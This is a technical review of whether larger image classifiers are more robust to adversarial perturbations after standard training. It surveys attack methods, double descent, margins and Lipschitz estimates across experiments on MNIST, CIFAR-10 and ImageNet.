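# Model size and adversarial robustness under standard training

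## Robustness, model size and the puzzle

Neural networks that classify images well can still mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to see. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps its correct answers under such changes. Standard training fits a model to unmodified examples and includes no defence against these changes. Some experiments have nonetheless found that larger networks are harder to fool than smaller ones after standard training, an effect that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) noted early on in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Other work suggests the opposite, and Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, call the claims about size contradictory.

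### Perturbations, norms and accuracy

A classifier with K classes computes K scores for an input x and outputs the class with the highest score. Suppose the classifier correctly assigns x to class c. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines another input z as adversarial if the classifier puts it in a class other than c, z lies within a distance ε of x, and z is a valid input (for images, every pixel value lies between 0 and 1). The difference δ = z − x is the adversarial perturbation, and ε is the attack radius.

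A radius is meaningful only for a given way of measuring distance. The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line length. The same perturbation can have very different sizes under the two norms. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, a common L-infinity radius is 8/255, or about 0.031. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so a perturbation that changes every number by 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 1.74. Croce and Hein's L2 tests on the same photographs use a radius of only 0.5.

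Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test examples that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius. Mądry and colleagues trained a network in the standard way on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it reached a clean accuracy of 99.2%. When they changed each pixel by up to 0.3 with a simple attack, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

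### Two training objectives

Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss of a classifier f on an input x with the label y. The standard risk R(f) is the average of this loss over the data distribution. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f) is simply the error rate. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, separate out the additional loss that perturbations cause. This is the excess adversarial risk:

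G(f) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of { ℓ(f(x + δ), y) − ℓ(f(x), y) } ]

E is the average over the data. With the 0/1 loss, G(f) equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. For the MNIST network above, G(f) is at least 92.8 percentage points, and a stronger attack could only raise that figure.

The two ways of training then correspond to two objectives:

- standard training: minimise R(f)
- adversarial training: minimise R(f) + λ·G(f)

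The number λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the excess risk. At λ = 1 the second objective becomes the one most of the literature uses. The term ℓ(f(x), y) does not depend on δ, so it can move outside the maximum, and its average is R(f):

G(f) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ] − R(f)

Adding R(f) cancels the last term and leaves the average worst-case loss, which Mądry and colleagues set out to minimise. Their procedure perturbs each training example to raise the current network's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed example. In practice, standard and adversarial training both average the loss over a finite training set and replace the 0/1 loss with a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which penalises a low predicted probability for the correct class.

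The definition of G(f) assumes that y remains the correct label everywhere within the radius. Suggala and colleagues object that a large enough perturbation can change what an image shows, in which case a classifier that changes its answer is not making a mistake. They propose counting only perturbations that don't change the label given by a reference classifier, such as a human viewer. Most experiments use the simpler definition with a small radius.

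### How attacks estimate robust accuracy

Nobody can try every perturbation within the radius, so experimenters search for one that works. The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to raise the loss, and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction:

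z = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step, which works well where the loss is close to linear around the input x but can miss adversarial examples where the loss curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves the result back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the permitted region. Experimenters often start it from a random point near x and can restart it several times. Measured robustness depends on the attack used. One of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

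PGD still requires someone to choose a step size and a loss function. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove those choices by running four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a ratio of score differences. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the model's scores, so it needs no gradients. An example counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

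An attack can miss adversarial perturbations that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. One common cause is gradient masking, a property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks miss these perturbations. Croce and Hein explain that large scores alone can cause it. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the predicted probability of the chosen class towards 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. The ratio loss in AutoAttack avoids this because scaling the scores doesn't change it. In the most extreme case they report, a defended CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% robust accuracy against the cross-entropy attack alone and 0.00% against the full ensemble. Across 49 models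 without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original publication in all but one case, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases.

The same problem can affect comparisons across model sizes. If larger networks fit their training data more closely and produce more extreme scores, a weak attack could fail on them more often, making size appear to improve robustness. Gupta and colleagues suspected that attack failures of this general kind explained the contradictory findings, because earlier comparisons had used PGD without checking that it worked.

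### Capacity and double descent

A model's capacity is a measure of how rich a set of functions it can represent. Experimenters usually vary it by changing the number of parameters or the width, which is the number of units in each layer. In the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as capacity grows. Small models miss real structure in the data, somewhat larger ones capture it, and still larger ones begin to fit chance patterns in the training sample.

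Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve past the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit its training data exactly. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits in ten classes and found the threshold at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units in their design. That is one parameter for each combination of example and class. Test error was high near the threshold and fell again beyond it, a pattern they named double descent.

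In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in deeper networks. They also found that the threshold depends on more than parameter count. They define the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error. Longer training raises this number. Giving a fraction of the training examples random wrong labels, known as label noise, makes the data harder to fit and so moves the threshold towards larger models.

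Label noise also sharpens the peak. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, Nakkiran and colleagues saw test error level off around the threshold, and the plateau grew into a peak as they added noise. Their intuition is that a model at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit the training data, so making it fit even a few wrong labels distorts it everywhere. On this view, a much larger model can fit the data exactly in many ways, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels with little damage elsewhere. Peaks also appeared without label noise, both in test error on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, and in robust test error under adversarial training.

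Later work suggests the peak is less universal. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023), test error on MNIST fell steadily with width when the labels were clean, but a peak formed with 10% or 20% label noise. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also treats the peak as dependent on the model and the task. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity for non-linear models, early stopping can remove the effect, and scaling studies of language models and vision transformers generally do not show it. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces the effect in a linear model, which shows that it is not specific to neural networks, and traces it back to about three decades before it became widely known. For robustness, the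 peak matters less than the part of the curve to its right, where every model fits the training data but larger ones predict better.

Belkin and colleagues attribute that second fall in error to smoothness. They fitted ten data points with a single input variable, using a simple network whose first layer is random and fixed. With 40 random units, the coefficient norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, was about 695. With 4,000 units it was about 159, and the fitted curve was visibly smoother. They chose the exact fit with the smallest norm, and a larger network offers more functions to choose from, including closer approximations to the smoothest exact fit. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports a related pattern in convolutional networks wide enough to fit CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels. Over the course of training, double descent appeared both in test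 error and in the size of the input Jacobian, the table of derivatives that describes how fast the outputs change as the input changes.

### Three meanings of margin

Smoothness affects robustness through margins, and the literature uses "margin" for three different quantities. The class margin is the distance between examples of different classes, which depends only on the data. The score gap is the difference between a classifier's highest and second-highest scores at a given input. The boundary distance is how far an input must move before the classifier's prediction changes. Only the boundary distance directly determines whether an attack of radius ε can succeed.

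The class margin limits the boundary distance. If two examples with different labels lie a distance D apart, a classifier that gets both right must change its answer somewhere on the line between them, so at least one lies within D/2 of the boundary. A wide class margin makes a robust classifier possible, but a particular classifier's boundary may still lie close to the examples.

The score gap bounds the boundary distance from below, provided that the scores change slowly. Let h(x) be the lead of the predicted class over one rival, that is, the difference between their scores. The Lipschitz constant L of h is the largest ratio of a change in h to the change in the input that produced it, so a perturbation δ can reduce the lead by at most L·‖δ‖. For the rival to catch up, the lead must fall from h(x) to zero, and therefore

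‖δ‖ ≥ h(x) / L

When there are several rivals, dividing the score gap by the largest of their Lipschitz constants gives a radius that is safe against all of them. Gupta and colleagues state this relation and credit it to Hein and Andriushchenko (2017).

If a classifier gives an input the scores 5, 2 and 1, the gap between the top two scores is 3. If no score difference changes by more than L = 6 per unit of L2 distance, the decision boundary is at least 3/6 = 0.5 away, and every L2 attack with a smaller radius fails. With L = 30, the guaranteed distance falls to 0.1. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the gap to 30 and L from 6 to 60, which leaves the guarantee at 0.5, so confident scores alone do not make a classifier robust. The true distance to the boundary can be much larger than the bound, because L is the maximum rate of change anywhere in the input space, and a function may be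 steep far from the data and nearly flat around it.

### Why larger models might have been worse

Extra capacity permits both smoother and more irregular fits. Suppose the training set consists of one point at −1 with the label A and one at +1 with the label B. A model that can only place a single threshold can put it at 0, a distance of 1 from both points. A more flexible model can use the same threshold but also label a narrow strip between 1.05 and 1.10 as A. Both models fit the data perfectly, but shifting the point at +1 by 0.05 is enough to fool the second. If test points seldom fall in the strip, it will barely affect clean accuracy.

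Greater capacity can still be necessary for robustness. Mądry and colleagues point out that a straight line may separate a set of points but cut through the small squares of allowed perturbations around them. A boundary that avoids every square may have to bend, and a small model may be unable to represent it. But a model's ability to represent such a boundary doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

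Standard training minimises R(f), and its objective does not include G(f). In Belkin and colleagues' example with random units, an explicit rule favoured smooth solutions by choosing the one with the smallest norm. For ordinary neural networks, they had only a conjecture that the usual training algorithms favour small norms. Double descent concerns average error on unmodified test points, and a classifier can do well on that average while keeping many narrow strips like the one above. Explaining why larger networks would be more robust after standard training requires showing why training would find, among all the functions that fit the data, one whose boundary stays away from the examples.

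## The first experiments on network size under both kinds of training

Between 2016 and 2019, three groups of researchers trained networks of several sizes, some with standard training and some with adversarial training. After adversarial training, the larger networks generally did better in all three studies. After standard training, larger networks held up better under attack in two of the studies, but in the third, robustness peaked at an intermediate size. The networks are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

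### How the studies varied size

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from Inception v3, a convolutional network, which detects patterns by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolutional layer by a factor ρ between 0.5 and 2. The number of weights in a layer depends on how many filters that layer and the previous one have, so the parameter count grows roughly with ρ², and the largest network had about 16 times as many parameters as the smallest. At each value of ρ, they trained one network with adversarial training and one without.

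On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a convolutional network with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling the layers until they were 16 times as wide. On CIFAR-10, they compared only two networks, a ResNet (a deep convolutional network with shortcuts around its layers) and a version ten times as wide. Suggala and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of up to several hundred units on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they varied the width of VGG11, an eleven-layer convolutional network.

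All three groups limited the L-infinity norm of the perturbations. The table gives the radii on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Study | Data | What changed | Attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | ImageNet | filters per layer, 0.5 to 2 times the usual number | 0.008 to 0.063 |
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | width, 1 to 16 times | 0.3 |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | width, 1 or 10 times | 0.031 |
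| Suggala and colleagues | MNIST | hidden units, up to several hundred | 0.01 to 0.15 |
| Suggala and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | width, up to 2 times | 0.01 and 0.03 |

The MNIST radius of 0.3 comes from the revised version of the paper by Mądry and colleagues. The first version used 0.1.

The groups also measured robustness differently. Mądry and colleagues reported accuracy under attack. Suggala and colleagues reported the error rate under attack, the sum of standard and excess adversarial risk. Kurakin and colleagues divided accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, so a ratio of 1 means the attack did not lower accuracy.

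### Size after standard training

The CIFAR-10 experiment by Mądry and colleagues gives the clearest numbers. They trained both networks in three ways: on unmodified photographs, on photographs perturbed with the one-step attack FGSM, and on photographs perturbed with the multi-step attack PGD. They tested each network on all three kinds of input.

| Training | Test input | Original width | Ten times as wide |
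|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | unmodified | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| Standard | FGSM | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| Standard | PGD | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | unmodified | 87.4% | 90.3% |
| On FGSM examples | FGSM | 90.9% | 95.1% |
| On FGSM examples | PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | unmodified | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| On PGD examples | FGSM | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| On PGD examples | PGD | 43.7% | 45.8% |

After standard training, the wider network was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the narrow one on unmodified photographs, 5.2 points more accurate under FGSM, and 2.7 points more accurate under PGD. The excess adversarial risk under FGSM fell from 65.2 to 62.5 points, so width reduced the damage from that attack. Under PGD it barely changed, from 91.9 to 91.7 points, so the wider network's advantage there came almost entirely from its higher accuracy on unmodified photographs.

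Mądry and colleagues summarised the finding as "capacity alone helps", but they claimed the benefit only against one-step attacks and said it was greater at smaller radii. They also found that attacks built on one network worked less well on another as capacity grew. The first version of the paper also reports that networks became significantly more accurate on adversarial inputs when standard training continued long past the point needed for good clean accuracy. This matters for comparisons of size because networks of different sizes may fit their training data at different speeds.

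Suggala and colleagues also found, using small perturbations, that the error rate under attack fell as they enlarged the networks, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They kept the radii small because their theoretical explanation requires that some best-possible classifier give the same answer throughout the radius around almost every example. Even so, the CIFAR-10 networks remained fragile. The plot of their error rates under attack runs from 0.65 to 0.95, so the best of them classified at most about 35% of the perturbed photographs correctly. A fall in the error rate under attack can also come partly from better accuracy on clean images, as the PGD figures above illustrate.

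On ImageNet, clean accuracy rose with ρ over the whole range, though the gains shrank. But for networks without adversarial training, Kurakin and colleagues found that the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy peaked at an intermediate value of ρ. They suggested that networks grow more robust with size until they are large enough to "overfit in some respect".

A second comparison in the same paper had the opposite result. Adding two blocks of layers to the standard Inception v3 raised its clean accuracy from 78.4% to 78.7%. Under a one-step attack with a radius of 8/255, accuracy rose from 27.2% to 30.0%, and its ratio to clean accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.38. The deeper network also did better at the other three radii tested. The gain is larger than the difference between two ordinary copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, which had error rates of 65% and 66% under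 FGSM on 1,000 images, but two copies are too few to rule out chance. Because the extra blocks changed several features of the architecture at once, Kurakin and colleagues then varied only the number of filters.

### Size after adversarial training

Kurakin and colleagues used a milder form of adversarial training than the later PGD procedure. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions and gave these less weight in the loss than the unmodified images. They drew the radius at random for each example, up to 16/255, and made the perturbation by taking one step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

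They chose this attack because FGSM uses the true label, so a network trained on FGSM examples can learn to read the label from the traces the attack leaves. They named this effect label leaking. One of their networks scored 76.6% on unmodified images and 88.7% on images perturbed with FGSM at a radius of 8/255. The same thing probably happened to the FGSM-trained networks in the table above. The wide one reached 95.1% under FGSM, more than its clean accuracy, but 0.0% under PGD, so its apparent robustness was specific to the attack it had trained on.

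With the least-likely-class attack, the ratio on ImageNet rose consistently with ρ. It approached 1 for one-step attacks when networks had twice the normal number of filters. Kurakin and colleagues could not train networks large enough to find where the improvement ended. Larger networks were usually more robust to attacks with many small steps too, but no network came close to a ratio of 1 under these attacks.

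Multi-step attacks sharply reduced the accuracy of these networks at every size. Under an attack that took repeated small steps towards the least likely class, the adversarially trained Inception v3 of normal size kept 29.1% accuracy at a radius of 2/255 and 1.5% at 16/255, compared with 23.3% and 0.7% for the network with standard training. Kurakin and colleagues also added multi-step examples to the training set but saw no benefit, and they suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

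Mądry and colleagues did get robustness from multi-step training, though on smaller images and with fewer classes. On CIFAR-10, even the narrow ResNet reached 43.7% accuracy under PGD, so robustness there did not require a very wide network. Making the network ten times wider added 2.1 points under PGD and 7.9 points on unmodified images. Compared with standard training at the same width, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 13.3 points in the narrow network and 7.9 points in the wide one.

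The narrow network could not fit the PGD-perturbed training examples well, ending with an average loss of 1.11, while the wide network fitted them almost completely, with a loss of 0.0218. Yet the wide network still misclassified more than half of the test photographs under PGD. At that width, the main difficulty was extending robustness to new examples rather than fitting the training examples.

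When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest MNIST networks against PGD, the networks learned to predict the same digit for every image, although standard training could make the same architecture accurate. The training objective helps explain this. With ten equally common digits, a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong 90% of the time, and no perturbation can increase that error. A small network that classifies 95% of unmodified digits correctly but misclassifies all of them under attack has a worst-case error of 100%. A network too small to be both accurate and robust therefore scores better by always giving the same answer.

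Suggala and colleagues measured the clean error of adversarially trained networks. With the excess risk weighted at λ = 1, clean error fell as capacity grew on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It ranged from roughly 2% to 10% on MNIST, with perturbation radii of 0.05 and 0.1, and from roughly 20% to 50% on CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.01 and 0.03. Kurakin and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect with depth. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 percentage points in the normal Inception v3 and by 0.6 in the deeper one.

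### What could explain the intermediate optimum

Of these results, only the peak on ImageNet conflicts with the idea that size improves robustness under standard training. The published numbers show two measurement problems that could have produced or exaggerated the peak. Other explanations depend on quantities that nobody measured across the range of ρ.

One problem with the ratio is that it could fall while accuracy under attack still improved, because clean accuracy kept rising with ρ. Suppose clean accuracy rose from 76% to 79% while the ratio fell from 0.360 to 0.350. Accuracy under attack would rise slightly, from 27.4% to 27.7%, so the larger network would be better by Suggala and colleagues' measure but worse by the ratio. This can explain only a small decline in the ratio, however, because accuracy under attack must also fall once the ratio falls by a larger proportion than clean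 accuracy rises.

The attacks were also unreliable. The standard Inception v3 kept 27.2% accuracy under the one-step attack at a radius of 8/255 and 29.5% at 16/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, since every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255. The one-step attack must therefore have missed some adversarial perturbations. Taking more steps did not always fix this. At 16/255, accuracy was 25.9% under repeated FGSM steps but 0.7% under repeated steps towards the least likely class, so the repeated FGSM attack overstated robust accuracy by about 25 points.

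If the attacks failed more often on medium-sized networks, measured robustness could peak there even if true robustness did not. It is not known whether this happened, and later experimenters had to add checks for failed attacks. Using the strongest attack would not have resolved the question at large radii either, because when accuracy is already below 1%, the ratio can show almost no difference between sizes.

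The apparent optimum on the ImageNet curve for standard training could also be due to chance. Each point comes from a single network, so one lucky run near the middle of the range would produce it. Training several networks at each ρ would show how much of the curve is noise.

The CIFAR-10 experiments compared two widths, which can show that the wider network is better but can't reveal a peak between them. The MNIST experiments covered more sizes, but began with networks so small that the whole range may lie on the rising side of a curve that turns down later. The results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet could therefore be compatible. Attack radius is a less likely cause of the disagreement, because the ImageNet radii include those used on CIFAR-10. The radii aren't quite equivalent, though, because the same per-pixel limit permits a larger L2 change on ImageNet images, which have many more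 pixels.

The overfitting explanation from Kurakin and colleagues remains a conjecture. Overfitting in the usual sense would lower accuracy on new images, but clean accuracy never fell as ρ grew. The explanation would require the larger networks to learn patterns that help on unmodified images but fail easily under attack. That is possible under standard training, but the experiment did not test for it.

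A related explanation is how closely the networks fitted their training data. Kurakin and colleagues remark that leading ImageNet models of the time typically had high training error, which would place their own networks below the interpolation threshold. The CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues had average training losses under 0.004 after standard training, which suggests that both widths fitted the data almost exactly. The two experiments may therefore have covered different parts of the capacity curve. If robustness followed a double-descent pattern, it might decline as networks approached the threshold and recover beyond it, at ρ greater than 2. Clean accuracy on ImageNet did not decline in this way, so the pattern would have to appear in robustness alone.

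Training time could have a similar effect. Kurakin and colleagues generally trained for about 150,000 steps, around the point where accuracy levelled off. If long training improves robustness, as the first version of the paper by Mądry and colleagues reports, and larger networks need more steps to benefit, a fixed schedule would disadvantage the largest networks. Separating that effect from size would require training each network for several lengths of time and recording its training error and robustness.

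## Later experiments on width with standard training

Two later studies compared many more networks after standard training. Borji trained 26 and Gupta and colleagues trained 30, and in both studies the larger networks generally kept more of their accuracy under attack. Borji asked whether larger networks are more robust only because they are more accurate, and Gupta and colleagues asked whether failed attacks had misled earlier experimenters. Other researchers measured how quickly a network's outputs change with its input, and found that this sensitivity can peak near the interpolation threshold and then fall as networks get wider.

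### Accuracy as an alternative explanation

*Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* (Borji, 2022) tested five types of small convolutional network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images in MNIST's format. The networks had roughly 10,000 to 1 million parameters. Borji trained each network five times, averaged the results, and attacked with FGSM and 20-step PGD under an L-infinity limit.

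He plotted the average of clean and attacked accuracy against the number of parameters. This average tended to rise with size on all three datasets, more strongly for PGD than for FGSM, but the gains levelled off and some larger networks were less robust than smaller ones. The five types of network differed in filter size and pooling as well as parameter count.

Because the plotted average includes clean accuracy, it would rise with size even if larger networks were no better under attack. Borji therefore divided each network's results by its clean accuracy. The upward trend weakened but did not disappear. He called this check preliminary and did not draw a firm conclusion.

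On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues used the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy, which is the share of correctly classified examples that withstand the attack. If this ratio is 50% at every model size, raising clean accuracy from 90% to 95% raises robust accuracy only from 45% to 47.5%. For robust accuracy to reach 60% instead, the ratio would have to rise to about 63%, and something other than clean accuracy would have to explain most of the gain.

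The same calculation changes the interpretation of the CIFAR-10 result of Mądry and colleagues, where the wider network gained about as much accuracy under PGD as on unmodified photographs. Of the photographs that the narrow network classified correctly, it still classified only 0.9% correctly under PGD. At that rate, the wider network's extra clean accuracy would have added about 0.02 points under attack, but the actual gain was 2.7 points. The rate rose to 3.7% in the wider network, so clean accuracy alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

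Assuming a constant survival rate probably overstates how much of the gain in robustness comes from higher accuracy. The examples that only a larger network gets right are likely to be difficult ones, close to its decision boundary and easy to push across it. Still, dividing by clean accuracy can't rule out a common cause, since learning better features might make a network both more accurate and more robust. Comparing networks with nearly equal clean accuracy is more informative.

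Borji's training runs were also short, at 10 passes through the data on MNIST and FashionMNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10. His networks used dropout, which switches off random units during training and makes an exact fit harder. Many of the networks probably never fitted their training data exactly, whatever their size, so his results may be weak evidence about networks beyond the interpolation threshold. Borji saw the results as support for the law of robustness, a theorem that links smooth fitting to parameter count.

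### Ten widths and a check for failed attacks

Gupta and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on MNIST, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths with the depth fixed. In the first version of their paper, they used 3,000 MNIST images and 20,000 CIFAR-10 images for training. In the revised version, they used 80% of the standard training sets, or 48,000 and 40,000 images, and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. More training data moves the interpolation threshold towards larger networks, so the two versions test size under different conditions. Larger networks did better in both versions.

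For each network, they plotted the error rate against the attack radius, starting from a radius of zero. A smaller area under this curve means greater robustness. They used PGD with an L2 limit as the main attack, repeated it with an L-infinity limit, and then ran AutoAttack.

The larger networks had lower error under attack in all three families, and the trend was the same with AutoAttack as with PGD. Some of the smaller networks were already close to perfect on unmodified test images, so extra width could add little clean accuracy, but it still reduced the error under attack. This is better evidence against the accuracy explanation than Borji's normalised trend, because if clean accuracy stays the same while robust accuracy rises, the survival rate must rise too.

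AutoAttack was one safeguard against overestimating robustness. The other was a software package called Indicators of Attack Failure, which Pintor and colleagues published in 2022. An attack that follows gradients can fail in several ways:

- The gradients may carry no useful information, as in gradient masking.
- A badly chosen step size or too few steps may stop the search before it finds an adversarial example.
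- The code may contain an error.

The package uses six indicators to check the attack's search for signs of known failures. Gupta and colleagues found that none was triggered. The agreement with AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, strengthens this result. Known kinds of failure are therefore unlikely to explain the advantage of larger networks in these experiments, though the indicators could miss a new kind.

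Gupta and colleagues tested each network on 1,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points when robust accuracy is near 50%. Small differences between neighbouring widths are therefore weak evidence that width matters. The large differences between the smallest and largest networks are more reliable.

They also trained with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at every step. Weight decay is common in standard training and isn't a defence against attacks, but it explicitly favours small weights, which tend to produce smoother functions. The results therefore can't show whether training would lead to robust solutions without it. The same amount of weight decay may also affect narrow and wide networks differently.

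Finally, they saved each network at the point in training where its accuracy on images held back from training (validation accuracy) was highest. Networks of different widths may have reached that point after different numbers of passes through the training data, and some may not yet have fitted that data exactly. Part of the apparent effect of width could therefore be due to differences in training time.

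### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

If larger networks had smaller Lipschitz constants L and similar score gaps h, the bound h/L would guarantee a greater minimum distance to the decision boundary. Computing L exactly is impractical for a network of realistic size, so researchers compute upper and lower bounds on it.

The usual upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. This bound can be far too large because one layer may shrink the directions that the previous layer stretches. Suppose the first layer multiplies one input direction by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product is 100. But together the two layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

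Researchers get a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant by measuring the slope at a sample of inputs and taking the largest value. The slope at an input is the largest rate of change in any direction there, calculated from the Jacobian. The true constant may be larger, because the function may be steeper at inputs outside the sample.

Gupta and colleagues added both estimates in the revised version of their paper. For the lower bound, they added random noise to every image in the test set 100 times and recorded the steepest change in any difference between two scores. The upper bound did not decrease meaningfully as the networks grew. Among the fully connected networks and the ResNets, networks with higher robust accuracy had smaller lower bounds. This pattern did not hold for the convolutional networks, although they also became more robust with width.

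A growing score gap could explain the results for the convolutional networks. If the gap h grows faster than L, the guaranteed distance increases even though the network has become more sensitive. An estimate of L alone cannot show this.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tested whether the lower or upper bound on a network's steepest slope is closer to the true value. They trained a network on points in a small two-dimensional square and measured its slope at a million locations. The steepest slope they found was 144, compared with a lower bound of 136 from the training points alone and a layer-by-layer upper bound of 389. For a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. They also searched for steeper slopes in a smaller ResNet by blending the 1,000 ImageNet examples where its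 slope was steepest, but the slopes less than doubled. The sampled lower bound is therefore usually the more informative estimate, at least near the data.

### Sensitivity across the interpolation threshold

In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) examined how sensitivity changes with width. They trained convolutional networks and ResNets at 64 widths each, without weight decay or batch normalisation (a common method of rescaling values inside a network). They trained the convolutional networks for 500 passes over the training data and the ResNets for 4,000. Their CIFAR-10 runs included up to 20% wrong labels, while their CIFAR-100 runs had none.

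Their estimate is the square root of the average squared slope at the training images. It rose with width until about the interpolation threshold and then fell, closely following the test error. The layer-by-layer upper bound also peaked near the threshold. They saw the same pattern when they measured slopes on test images and on random noise. They found similar curves for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and for translation models.

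With 20% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks first fitted all the training data at a base width of 14, with fewer than 100,000 parameters. In the MNIST experiment of Belkin and colleagues, this threshold matched one parameter per combination of example and class, which would be nearly 500,000 parameters here. Researchers therefore need to measure training error to know which networks are beyond the threshold.

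Khromov and Singh found a matching pattern on CIFAR-100, using convolutional networks and averaging over four runs. The steepest slope at any training image, the average slope, and the upper bound all rose until the interpolation threshold and then declined. They also reported similar trends for fully connected networks and vision transformers, on several datasets and with a different loss function.

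The behaviour during training suggests why the peak occurs. Networks start with small weights and almost flat outputs, which become steeper as the networks fit the data. In the experiments of Gamba and colleagues, small networks stopped improving early and their sensitivity levelled off. Networks near the threshold needed long training to fit the data, and their sensitivity rose throughout. Much wider networks fitted the data quickly, after which their sensitivity rose only slowly. For most layers, the distance the weights moved from their starting values, relative to the size of those values, also peaked near the threshold. A wide network may therefore stay smoother because it needs to change less to fit the data.

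Gamba and colleagues also derived a relation between sensitivity to the input and sensitivity to the weights. The idea is easiest to see in the first layer. Suppose that layer multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of one output score with respect to Wx. The two gradients of the score are then

- with respect to the input: Wᵀg
- with respect to the weights: g xᵀ

Both contain g. The first has a norm of at most ‖W‖·‖g‖, and the second has a norm of exactly ‖g‖·‖x‖, so

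‖gradient with respect to x‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖gradient with respect to W‖

A score that barely responds to small changes in the weights must therefore also respond little to small changes in the input, unless W is large or x is small. The curvature of the training loss describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from a solution. In the experiments, curvature peaked near the threshold and fell in wider networks, as sensitivity did. This argument connects the two trends but does not explain why training leads wide networks to solutions with low curvature.

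The upper bounds in these two studies decreased beyond the threshold, whereas the one Gupta and colleagues calculated did not. Differences in training may be responsible. Khromov and Singh found that explicit regularisation (methods such as weight decay that discourage complicated solutions) can weaken the peak in both the loss and the Lipschitz estimates, which leaves a smaller decrease to observe. Saving networks at their best validation accuracy could have a similar effect, since it can stop sensitivity from building up in networks near the threshold.

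### What label noise contributes

Wrong labels make a function steeper by forcing it to change its answer over short distances. If the lead of class A over class B must be +3 at one image and −3 at another 10 units away, the lead must change by at least 0.6 per unit somewhere between them. If a wrong label requires the same change between images only 2 units apart, the minimum rises to 3 per unit. A network that fits every wrong label must make many of these steep changes, and correctly labelled images nearby may end up within the attack radius of a boundary.

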